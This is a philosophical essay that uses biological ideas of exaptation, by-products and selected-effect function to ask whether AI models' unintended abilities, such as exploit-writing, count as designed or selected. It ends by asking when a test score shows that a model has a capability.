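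Comparing species can show that a trait is older than its use, or at least independent of it. Young mammals have gaps between the bones of the skull, which let the head change shape during birth. Darwin agreed that the gaps help and may even be indispensable, but noted that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too. He concluded that the gaps result from the way skulls grow, and that mammals took advantage of them.

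Many clam species have branching ridges or chevrons of colour on their shells, and the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that most of these patterns do nothing for the animal. Some can't be seen while the clam is alive, because it is buried in sediment or its shell has a thick covering. But in one oddly flattened species the pattern forms translucent triangles, and algae living inside the clam grow beneath them. A biologist who knew only that species might well conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light.

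Gould and Vrba thought biologists had made this mistake about the spotted hyena. Female spotted hyenas have an enlarged clitoris that looks like a penis, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred that the female organ had evolved for this greeting ceremony and wrote that no other purpose was conceivable. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that selection had favoured large, dominant females with high levels of male hormones, and that the unusual genitals were a side effect, later used in the ceremony. In 1979 Racey and Skinner found that female spotted hyenas had as much of these hormones in their blood as males, unlike females of two related species that have neither the dominance nor the unusual genitals. This fits the suggestion but does not prove it because, as Gould and Vrba admit, selection could have favoured the genitals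 for the ceremony, with dominance as the side effect.

A trait can also be an adaptation but no longer be useful. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the human appendix as an adaptation for digesting cellulose that no longer helps anyone. Reading, by contrast, is highly useful in most modern societies but is not an adaptation.

These terms fit AI models only partly. If Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview is right, the model's ability to write exploits arose as a by-product of general improvements. "Exaptation" fits less well, even once somebody uses the ability, because Gould and Vrba consider a trait useful if it helps its bearer survive and reproduce, and an exploit that enriches a criminal does nothing comparable for the model. "By-product" is the safer term because it describes only how the ability arose.

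### How far back to look

"Exaptation" is a difficult category because evolution modifies existing parts, so nearly every adaptation began as something else. Gould and Vrba describe, without insisting that it is true, a common account in which feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and feathers were used for flight only later. On this account, feathers are an exaptation for flight if one starts from the warm-blooded running ancestor, but much of their present form is an adaptation for flight if one starts from the first flying bird.

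*Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, uses penguins to argue that a trait does not need a new word just because its use has changed. Penguins swim with wings that their ancestors used to fly. The earliest known fossil penguins were already flightless swimmers, but their wings were less modified for swimming than those of later species. Selection has therefore reshaped the wing for its present use, which is what biologists ordinarily mean by adaptation.

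Gould and Vrba had anticipated part of this. They say that any complex trait probably combines an old basic design with later modifications for its new role, and that biologists can in principle separate the two. This works for the black heron of Africa, which stands in shallow water and spreads its wings forward like an umbrella. The shade helps it see fish. Its wings appear no different from those of closely related herons that do not fish this way, but the habit of spreading them seems to have a genetic basis. So the posture is an adaptation for fishing and the wing is an exaptation. A penguin's wing is much harder to divide this way because selection has modified nearly all of it. The objection has less force against pure by-products. The umbilicus of an ordinary snail is not an adaptation from any starting date, because selection never favoured it for anything.

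Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of function, published in 1994, deals with the problem by fixing how far back to look. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes the full definition, which comes to this:

A trait's function is to do F if and only if two conditions hold. The trait must belong to a family of copied items, and one reason such items exist now must be that earlier ones succeeded under selection *in the recent past* because doing F contributed to the fitness of the organisms (or other biological systems) that had them.

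This is a selected-effect theory with a time limit. It makes flight a function of feathers even if they first evolved for warmth. It also implies that vestigial traits such as the appendix have no function even though selection once favoured them, which matches how biologists regard them. Paul Griffiths, who holds a similar theory, suggests that the period counted as recent must be long enough for a trait that contributed nothing to have noticeably decayed, given the mutation rate and population size.

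Schwartz objects that biologists seldom know how selection has recently acted on a trait. Selection needs heritable variation, and an important trait may hardly vary at all. Even if it does vary, selection may preserve it for a reason other than its apparent function. Suppose a mutation makes feathers worse both for flying and for keeping chicks warm. If the affected chicks die of cold before they ever fly, selection has maintained good feathers because they are warm, and flight might not be their function on the modern history theory.

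Researchers thought a mouse gene called *Syk* was crucial to the immune system and bred mice without it to confirm this. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore maintain the gene because of what it does in the embryo, whatever it does for immunity. Godfrey-Smith accepts that many claims about function would turn out false if traits mostly persist because of effects other than the ones biologists cite. Schwartz thinks this would make too many claims false and proposes a weaker condition. For F to be a trait's function, selection must have favoured the trait for doing F at some time, perhaps long ago, and doing F must have contributed to survival and reproduction recently.

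Schwartz's version seems easier to apply, but on both versions a trait can start as a by-product and acquire a function later, when selection begins to favour it for its effects. In a series of AI models, each built with knowledge of the last, these labels are therefore best applied to a particular model. If a company noticed a by-product in one model and deliberately rewarded it in the next, it would no longer be a by-product in the second model.

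### Activity and function in the human genome

The most public dispute about by-products in recent biology concerned DNA. Only a small part of the human genome codes for proteins. Some of the rest regulates genes or has other known roles, but much of it consists of repeated sequences, including transposable elements, which can copy themselves to new places in the genome. Gould and Vrba had already discussed the possibility that such elements accumulate without benefiting the organism, because they copy themselves well and do too little harm for selection to remove them.

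The ENCODE project, a large consortium with funding from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, set out to map what all this DNA does. *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* (2011) states the project's aim as finding and defining the "functional elements" of the genome. The consortium recorded several kinds of biochemical event: where cells copy DNA into RNA, where proteins that regulate genes attach to DNA, how the cell packages DNA, and which chemical marks are on the proteins that DNA winds around.

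The main results appeared in September 2012. According to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, they came from 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types. The consortium counted DNA as having a "biochemical function" if it took part in at least one of these events in at least one cell type, and 80 per cent of the genome met that standard. News reports announced that junk DNA, meaning DNA that does nothing for the organism, did not exist.

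Critics replied within months. *The Case for Junk DNA* (2014) describes them as objecting to an "extremely loose" definition of function. In 2013 the biologist Ford Doolittle made the point with a thought experiment about organisms such as lungfish, whose genomes are many times larger than ours although they are not obviously more complex. Suppose ENCODE were repeated on them. If the number of functional elements stayed about the same as in humans, most of the lungfish genome would be junk or have only a structural role. If the number rose with genome size, then either lungfish are far more complex than we are, or they spread the same functions over more DNA, or ENCODE's criterion counts many sites as functional that biologists normally would not. Doolittle thought the project had assumed too readily that everything in a cell is there for a reason. In *The Philosophical Approach*, an interview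 by Gitschier, he asks how far we are "noisy creatures" and how far "finely honed machines", and says that much of genomics wrongly assumes the second.

Dan Graur and colleagues were harsher in a paper that year. Comparisons between species suggested that selection was preserving less than 10 per cent of the genome. If 80 per cent was functional, at least 70 per cent must have functions that no mutation could damage, which they considered absurd. They also accused the consortium of making a simple logical error by concluding that DNA is functional because it shows biochemical activity, as functional DNA often does.

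Graur and colleagues said that ENCODE used a causal-role concept of function. That may be too generous to ENCODE, because Cummins's account of causal-role function requires a part's activity to help explain how a larger system can do something. A stretch of DNA that one type of cell occasionally copies into RNA, with no further effect, does not meet that condition.

The critics' own measure is based on evolutionary constraint. Mutations occur throughout the genome, and selection tends to remove the harmful ones. DNA that matters to the organism therefore changes more slowly over millions of years than DNA that does not. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands et al., 2014) reached its estimate by comparing pairs of mammal species at different evolutionary distances. Other estimates of this kind range from 3 to 15 per cent, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction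 of the Human Genome* (2020), and methods that allow for rapidly changing sequences tend to give the higher figures.

Constraint is not a perfect measure either. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE partly by arguing that biologists judge how conserved a sequence is by comparing it with sequences they have assumed to have no function. They added that DNA which regulates genes can change more freely than DNA which codes for proteins. The argument about regulation has some support. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) reports regulatory sequences that selection preserves specifically in primates, which a comparison with more distant mammals could easily miss. Rands and colleagues found about 70 million letters of constrained DNA outside genes and the main kinds of ENCODE element, so maps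 of activity can also miss DNA that matters. But these corrections are small compared with the gap between 8 and 80 per cent.

In 2014 members of the consortium, with Manolis Kellis as first author, restated its position. They described biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence as complementary, each with its own limitations, and acknowledged that much of the genome shows reproducible activity while apparently evolving without constraint. They also wrote that the maps were far more important than any interim estimate of how much of the genome was functional, in effect keeping the measurements but giving up the headline claim.

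The 80 per cent figure measures how much DNA does something detectable somewhere, and the 8.2 per cent figure measures how much DNA selection is preserving. The main problem was ENCODE's wording rather than its measurements, because it called the 80 per cent "functional", which suggests that selection is preserving it. An evaluator would make the same mistake by treating a high score on an exploit test as evidence that a model is *for* writing exploits.

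### Abilities that come along with others

Single cases like the hyena and the clam, however many there are, cannot show how common by-products are. To count by-products, Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, studied metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that a cell uses to turn food into the substances it is made of. A bacterium is "viable" on a food source if its network can produce everything it needs for growth with that source as its only supply of carbon and energy. Barve and Wagner asked whether a network that is viable on one source is usually viable on others too.

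They worked with computer models. From databases they compiled a list of 5,906 reactions known to occur in some organism, and they treated a network as a selection of 1,397 of these, the number in the standard model of the bacterium *E. coli*. To find out whether a network is viable, they used a method called flux balance analysis, which solves the problem

maximise c·v, subject to Sv = 0 and a ≤ v ≤ b

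Here v lists the rates of all the reactions, and S records how many molecules of each substance each reaction uses up or produces. The condition Sv = 0 means no substance inside the cell accumulates or runs out. The rates are limited by a and b, and c·v measures the production of new cell material. To be viable, a network had to make 63 essential building blocks.

Barve and Wagner then generated random networks that could live on glucose. Starting from the *E. coli* network, their program added a reaction at random from the list and deleted another at random. If the network was still viable on glucose, the program kept the change. Otherwise, it tried a different deletion. It saved a network after every 5,000 swaps until it had 500. The long intervals were necessary because *E. coli* can live on all 50 food sources in the study, and networks that still resembled it would have inherited that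 versatility.

Of the 500 networks, 96 per cent were viable on at least one of the 49 other sources. On average they could live on 4.86 others, and more than a third could live on six or more. Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure for each of the remaining sources, for a total of 25,000 networks. Glucose turned out to be fairly typical. Networks that had to live on acetate could live on 9.75 other sources on average, while those that had to live on deoxyadenosine, a component of DNA, could live on only 0.1. (The abstract also says that viability on glucose may bring viability on "up to 44" other sources, which is far from the typical network.)

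Selection for the additional abilities cannot explain them, because the program accepted or rejected each change only by whether the network could live on the one required source. The abilities probably arose because living on different sources uses mostly the same reactions. A network that can live on glucose already has the reactions to make all 63 building blocks, so it can live on another source whenever it also has a route from that source into those reactions. Consistent with this, networks were more often viable on sources only a few reactions away from the required one, though the correlation was moderate (−0.42) and the data were noisy.

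Barve and Wagner discuss most of their study's limits. They assumed that every cell could take in every food, but real cells that lack the right transport proteins would have fewer latent abilities. Some other simplifications have the opposite effect. They found more latent abilities when they used only reactions connected to the rest of metabolism, or looked at networks that grow especially fast. There is also some evidence from living cells. In one laboratory experiment, bacteria that evolved to grow better on the sugar xylose became able to grow equally well on arabinose, a sugar their ancestors could not use at all.

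The random networks show what is possible, but not how often evolution has used such abilities. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (2016) gives evidence for a different route, in which bacteria build up complex abilities one reaction at a time, and each addition is useful when it occurs because it lets them use some nutrient. In the paper's laboratory experiments, *E. coli* that had evolved to use one new nutrient adapted much more easily to a second. Latent abilities may therefore be common without being the main source of new traits.

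The result shows that a demanding requirement can bring other abilities with it, and that this need not be rare. It depends on the chemistry of metabolism, so it does not carry over directly to AI models. Networks that had met exactly the same requirement differed in which other foods they could live on, so Barve and Wagner could not predict a particular network's abilities from the requirement alone and had to test each one.

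### The evolved radio

In metabolism, the latent abilities played no part in whether a network survived, but an experiment in electronics produced an unintended ability that selection did favour. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer generated ways of connecting the transistors and set up each circuit on a real board through programmable switches. It then measured each circuit's output, and combined and mutated the designs, favouring those that scored best.

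The target frequency was 25 kilohertz. If a is the strength of the output and f its average frequency, the score was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 hertz, and simply a for anything lower. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewarded steadiness, and k is a constant. Layzell had included a because early attempts that rewarded only oscillation had failed. Transistors hardly ever start to oscillate by chance, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started.

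Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. When Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he saw weak signals whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. Each score was based on only 2 milliseconds of output, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The metal tracks of the circuit board and an open switch with a very high resistance served as an aerial.

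An engineer would call this a failure, because Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a receiver. But picking up radio waves raised the score that determined which designs the computer kept and copied. The effect therefore helps explain why those circuits were there, so in biological terms it was not a by-product. On a selected-effect theory, it would be their function, if a computer's scoring counts as selection. The experiment falls between evolution and engineering, since a person chose the score but not what would satisfy it.

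Many of the circuits that did not oscillate had another unplanned ability. When a hand came close to the board, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed. Bird and Layzell took this as confirmation of the very high resistance that radio reception requires. The score did not reward detecting hands, so this ability does look like a by-product, unlike radio reception, which was also unplanned but had helped the circuits survive.

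## Is a trained model designed, selected or neither?

Layzell chose the score used to select his circuits, but he did not plan the radio receivers that scored well. Developers of language models likewise choose the training objective and the data, but an automatic procedure, not a person, sets the billions of weights. When people say a model was "designed to" do something, they could mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false.

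### Five senses of "designed"

Let X be an ability, such as finding security flaws in software. "This model is designed to do X" could mean any of the following:

1. The developers wanted the model to do X.
2. The training objective rewards X directly, because the score measures how well the model does X.
3. The developers chose training data in order to teach X.
4. Training kept the weights that produce X because doing X lowered the loss (the quantity L that training reduces) or earned reward.
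5. The company released this version of the model, and not another, because of X.

Suppose a company wants an assistant for writing ordinary business software and gives no thought to security. It pre-trains a model on public text, then rewards it for code that passes automatic tests, none of which check for security flaws. The public text happens to include thousands of reports in which programmers explain a security flaw and show the fix. Spotting the flaw in the old code helps the model predict the rest of the report, so training keeps whatever in the weights makes this possible. The company then lets customers try three versions and releases their favourite, which they like because it warned them about security flaws that the other two missed.

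A second company wants a model that finds flaws in programs. It collects programs with known flaws and rewards the model for each flaw it identifies. But the tasks are so hard that the model never succeeds, so training has no successes to reinforce. The company releases the model anyway because it writes decent code.

| Sense of "designed to find flaws" | First company's model | Second company's model |
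|---|---|---|
| The developers wanted it | No | Yes |
| The objective rewards it directly | No | Yes |
| The developers chose data to teach it | No | Yes |
| Training kept it because it helped | Yes | No |
| The company released this version because of it | Yes | No |

Only the first model is useful to an attacker, although its developers never tried to make it so.

Changing only the training data can change what a model becomes. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which learns to rate loan applicants by matching the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With a different training set, the same starting network could have become a program for judging people's political affiliation or favourite films. So we cannot tell what SmartCredit is for just from the method used to adjust its weights.

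Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities. This most naturally means that the company neither rewarded them directly nor chose data to teach them. The statement leaves open whether training kept them because they helped with other tasks, and whether the company welcomed some of them.

A developer who sets the objective, picks the data, tests the result and starts again if it is wrong does much of what other product designers do. Merrell and colleagues argued that developers do not design a model's weights, just as a pianist does not design the networks that practice produces in the brain. But a developer can design a model without designing its weights, as a baker can design a loaf without arranging the bubbles in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly hold that AI models go through selection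 at least to the degree that other human artefacts do, because people make many design choices in building them. It therefore seems reasonable to say that a model as a whole can have the functions its developers aimed at and achieved. Whether it also has functions that nobody aimed at depends on whether training is a kind of selection.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Natural selection works on a population of organisms that differ from one another. New differences arise by mutation, which happens without regard to what would be useful.

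Gradient descent, the method behind most training of language models, works on a single set of weights, w. At each step, a computer takes a small batch of examples and calculates how the loss L would change if each weight were slightly larger. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. The computer then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − η∇L

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

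Natural selection acts on many variants that exist at once, some of which do better than others, whereas gradient descent normally has only one model. The calculation takes nearby settings of the weights into account, but nobody builds them and compares their performance. Natural selection also eliminates variants, while gradient descent keeps every step, even one that helps with the current batch but makes the model worse at something else. A later step may undo the damage. A model in training also doesn't reproduce as organisms do. Each step overwrites the previous weights, which are lost unless someone saved a copy.

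The weight changes also have a direction, whereas mutation is random. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this the crucial difference from natural selection, but they argue that training is still a selection process. They ask whether a model's internal states can represent the world, and on one family of theories, this requires functions that came from such a process. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, they argue, just as traits that increase fitness are. The difference in randomness does not matter, in their view, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

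They are probably right about direction. If helpful mutations were more frequent than harmful ones, hearts would still exist because they pump blood. The lack of a population is a bigger problem. If some configurations are "more likely" to persist, others should fail to, and it is not obvious what those are when one model changes step by step. Layzell's circuits fit the description much better, because many of them competed to be copied.

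### Selection without copying

Most selected-effect theories require copying, so on those theories gradient descent creates functions only indirectly or not at all. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) drops this requirement. It defines a trait's function as whatever the trait did that helped it to be copied more, or to last longer, than the alternatives in its population.

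Garson's main example comes from the brain. In the 1960s, researchers found that if a kitten cannot see with one eye from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye within a few months. Kittens blinded in both eyes keep the normal number of cells that respond to both, so disuse alone cannot explain the change. The working eye's connections must drive out the blind eye's. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, do not reproduce, but some survive at the expense of others. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has the function of doing whatever made it survive, which in this case is carrying visual information.

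Philosophers accept selected-effect theories because they separate functions from lucky accidents, explain why a trait is there and make sense of malfunction. An account that allows retention without copying also does all three, so Garson sees no principled reason to require copying.

But some kind of competition is still necessary for a function to arise. Under Hebb's rule, the link between two nerve cells grows stronger if one often activates the other. Garson says that this rule alone creates no functions, because the links don't compete, although it may amplify functions that already exist.

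If the theory did not require competition, it would apply to far too much. In an example Garson credits to the philosopher Kingsbury, hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, so resisting erosion would seem to be a function of their hardness. Garson replies that scattered rocks are not a population, because they do not affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbler, which do grind each other down. In a later paper, Garson concedes that requiring each member to interact with many others does not exclude such cases and that the theory needs a substantive revision, so what counts as selection is unsettled even for simple objects.

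Whether gradient descent involves competition depends on what one takes the competitors to be. The weights do not seem to compete, since each step adjusts all of them together and none survives by eliminating another. In this respect, training resembles Hebb's rule. But the *responses* that a model could give do compete. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate this with a simple learner that picks its responses at random and makes a response more likely after it succeeds. If uᵢ is a number attached to response i, one can write the probability of that response as

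pᵢ = uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ

Suppose a learner has two possible responses, and each starts with the number 1, so each has a probability of 1/2. One succeeds, and its number rises to 2. Its probability rises to 2/3 and the other's falls to 1/3, although the other's number is still 1. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that one can also read the probabilities as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness, which makes the learner a model of evolution.

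Reinforcement learning in post-training is fairly similar to selection, because it makes successful attempts more probable at the expense of the rest. Garson already counts learning by trial and error as a source of functions, so it would be odd to exclude reinforcement learning. Pre-training is less clear. The probabilities of all possible next words also add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, but the model doesn't try out words to see which succeed, because the text supplies the correct answer every time. The case for calling training "selection" is therefore stronger for abilities that were rewarded in post-training than for those acquired by predicting text. Even then, one has to extend Garson's theory, which is about biological functions and not artefacts.

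### What is a language model for?

Philosophers who accept that training can create functions still disagree about which functions a language model has. One popular view is that its only function is predicting the next token, and that everything else people do with it is just a use of that function. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that one could just as well call a model a mere number cruncher, since it predicts words by doing arithmetic. People don't say this, because training has optimised the arithmetic for prediction. But later training optimises the predictions for answering questions and giving advice, so by the same reasoning a model is more than a predictor.

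Grzankowski and colleagues support this with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer started selling it as a toy and improving it for play, with colours and moulds. As a result, it is now a toy, not just a wallpaper cleaner that people play with. The makers of WD-40 developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but they find no good evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so they conclude that it is still "just a water displacer". A language model that has been through post-training is like Play-Doh, because its makers refined it for its new uses.

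On this account, an ability is unintended if the company doesn't train for it. Suppose customers discover that a coding model is good at finding security flaws. If the company does nothing about it, the ability remains unintended, like the extra uses customers found for WD-40. Once the company starts to train for it, the ability becomes intended, like the use of Play-Doh as a toy after it was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner.

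The test is probably too strict. A company might learn that most of its customers buy WD-40 as a lubricant and keep the formula unchanged for that reason. The product would then still be on sale because it lubricates. Biologists allow for this kind of case, since selection can preserve a trait without changing it. Similarly, if a company keeps an old model on the market because customers use it to find flaws, that use helps explain why the model is still available, even if nobody has changed its weights.

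Coelho Mollo and Millière relate prediction to other tasks by distinguishing two kinds of function. A model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token. Its *ultimate* functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as making true statements. They are interested in functions that involve the world outside language, because they think a model's internal states need such functions to refer to anything. The clearest source of these functions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If they rank true answers higher, then producing true answers becomes one of the model's functions, and a false answer is a failure to perform it.

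More speculatively, they suggest that pre-training alone can create ultimate functions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a separate program could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered this activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model was using its record of the board. Training plausibly kept that record because it helped to predict moves, even though the training objective did not include the board.

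Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, distinguishes more sharply between the stages of training. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Williams holds that a system's task is fixed by whatever stabilised its behaviour in the past. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard yet. A model that still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" fails if its task is to give correct answers, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". On Williams's account, a purely pre-trained model has only the prediction task. Its answers are often true, but training never favoured them *for* being true. After training on human feedback, truth is no longer "merely a fortunate side effect", because it helped to cause the model's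 present behaviour.

Williams adds that part of a pre-trained model could still have the function of tracking facts about the world, as a step towards predicting words. This makes the disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière smaller than it looks. Part of a pre-trained model's weights could have the function of recognising flawed code even if the whole model's only function is prediction.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that post-training can determine whether a model's states are about the world. Models such as GPT-3 were already impressive before any fine-tuning, and Grindrod argues that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal" procedure made that difference. He agrees that pre-training alone does not give a model the required functions, but thinks its output can still be meaningful because the words have functions of their own. On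 Millikan's account, people keep using a word because it serves both speakers and hearers, and a word in a model's output belongs to the same lineage.

The objection that post-training is only a marginal change is weaker as a point about function than as a point about meaning. A feature's function depends on why it is there, not on how much work it took to add. Adding colours to wallpaper cleaner was a marginal chemical change, but it helped turn the cleaner into a toy, Play-Doh. And if Anthropic's description of post-training for Claude Mythos Preview is right, post-training is not always marginal.

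### When a by-product becomes a function

If later training can give a model new functions, an ability can start as a by-product and become a function. Suppose the first version of a model can find security flaws only because it is good at programming in general, and finding them never helped it in training. This ability is a by-product. The company notices it and trains a second version from the same weights, rewarding the model for each flaw it finds. The second version has the weights that produce this ability partly because the ability earned reward. If such training counts as selection, finding flaws is now a function under a selected-effect theory.

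The classification can change without any noticeable change in performance. After the first few rewards, the second version may score the same as the first, and it would be arbitrary to name the exact step at which the function appeared. Garson notes that if functions depend on populations, and being a population is a matter of degree, then having a function is too. Something similar seems true here, since reward may explain a little or a lot of why an ability is present.

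An ability that is a function in one model can also be a by-product in a later one. If the company trains a third model from scratch without rewarding it for finding flaws, and the ability appears anyway, it is a by-product again, even if the company sells all three models under the same name. But if the third model is a copy of the second, the ability is still there because of the earlier reward, so it remains a function. Biological traits tend to decay once selection stops maintaining them, but stored weights do not, so there is no comparable reason to say that a copied model loses a function over time.

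Companies sometimes train *against* an ability. Anthropic says it experimented with this for cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7. An ability that helped a model in pre-training could therefore count against it later. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology. An antibody with the evolved function of attacking foreign particles can also acquire, through selection within one body, the function of attacking healthy tissue. In a language model, an ability might keep the function it gained in pre-training while another structure in the weights gains the function of suppressing it. A low test score would not show whether the ability was gone or was present but blocked.

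An evaluator who calls an ability a "by-product" or a "function" should specify the model version and the training stages they considered, because a label that is correct for one version may be wrong for a later one from the same company.

### Does training leave any by-products?

One argument is that language models have no by-products at all, because predicting text is so demanding that almost any skill helps with it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some understanding of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook, and they suggest that training on prediction selects for the ability to track features of the world. Public text also contains programs, bug reports and discussions of attacks. If finding flaws helps a model predict those, then pre-training selected for that ability, as it did for every other skill that helps to predict something people have written.

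This is partly correct, because a skill isn't a by-product of *training* just because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Goldstein and Levinstein list writing code among the abilities that researchers have found in language models without explicit training. But if the training text contained code, being able to write it may well have lowered the loss. So training can select an ability that is a by-product of what the developers aimed at, as it did with the first company's flaw-finding model.

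But the fact that a skill would help doesn't show that it is there because it helped. Zebras' stripes entertain people on safari, and a zebra population might even benefit from the tourists, but as Garson notes, biologists think stripes evolved because they deter biting flies. Likewise, an ability must have made a difference during training to count as selected for.

It is possible to see from the mathematics of gradient descent how an ability can grow without making any such difference. Let S measure how well a model finds flaws. One small training step changes S by approximately

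ΔS ≈ −η ∇S·∇L

This is positive whenever the direction that lowers the loss also raises S. A batch of examples about ordinary business software, none involving a security flaw, can still raise S if the changes that improve the model's predictions on them also make it better at following how data moves through a program. The formula is the same whether or not finding flaws helped to lower the loss, so a falling loss and a rising S are not enough alone to distinguish a selected ability from a by-product.

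Barve and Wagner's metabolic networks are a useful comparison, since the reactions they needed to live on glucose also let them live on other foods. Even a very demanding requirement can produce by-products, as long as it leaves some abilities untested.

Long tasks are probably the most important case for language models. An attack on a company network may take dozens of steps, such as reading code, guessing how a program handles memory and trying again after a failure. Training may have favoured each of these skills many times, because each is useful in ordinary programming, without the model ever carrying out a whole attack. The component skills would then be selected, and the ability to combine them into an attack would be a by-product. This would hold even if training also rewards a general skill of combining skills, and an attack is one use of it. Attacking networks would not be a function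 of that general skill, just as digesting tiramisu is not a function of the digestive system, although digesting food is.

By-products can still exist under this argument, but they are harder to identify. An ability is a by-product if the model would have acquired it even when training contained nothing that the ability helped with. Testing this requires removing the relevant text or tasks from training and checking whether the ability still appears.

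## When does a successful test show that a model has a capability?

Asking how an ability arose makes sense only if the model has it, and a high test score does not always establish that. A student can get full marks in arithmetic by copying the answers without being able to add, or can fail through nerves despite being able to. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A test of an AI model records its performance, but evaluators usually want to know about its competence.

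*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an old analysis of human abilities to this problem. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. A pianist who is eating lunch is still able to play, because she would play if she tried. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", in a sense of trying that does not require a mind.

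### Test items and background conditions

Before testing an ability, an evaluator must decide what counts as exercising it. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who might be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. An evaluator could hand him some vases and check his verdicts, or ask him to list the features of a genuine Ming vase. These tests operationalise the same ability in two ways, each with its own test items and success conditions. Testing Kevin on vases from another dynasty would be informative only if those vases were similar enough to Ming vases.

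The evaluator must also decide what is part of the model. Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its weights and architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights). They treat everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing among likely next words, and any content filter. For Kevin, the background conditions include the lighting and how long he may look at each vase. Harding and Sharadin admit that this boundary is largely a convention, but it usefully implies that a perfect filter on harmful outputs would only mask the model's ability, even though the model and filter together would lack it. This fits Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards.

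### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin think any account of capabilities should meet three requirements. One is reliability, because a single success may be luck. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could by chance produce any answer a language model gives, but hardly anyone would say it can do much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token answer is about 1 in 10^470.

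An account of capability should also separate competence from performance, because a failure under poor conditions does not prove that the ability is absent. A person doesn't lose a skill when somebody dims the lights, and a model may fail under one prompt but succeed under another. How much help an evaluator may give the model is a separate question.

These two requirements suggest that a model can do something if it does it reliably in at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that most practitioners assume this. They object that even reliable success can be a coincidence, so they add a third requirement, non-coincidence. For example, Kevin may have seen all the vases before and remembered which were fake, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

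Models can pass a test by using shortcuts or by memorising the answers. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another, but much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when researchers wrote examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

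### The definition and the test for trying

To exclude coincidence, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. For a model M and an action φ, with the operationalisation already fixed, their definition comes to this:

A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the test items where its output is best explained as directed at doing that task.

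They call an output that meets the "best explanation" condition a case of the model trying. To find out whether it does, they propose changing the input and watching the output. The model is trying to φ if

- its output changes when the tester changes something relevant to φ, and
- its output stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant to φ.

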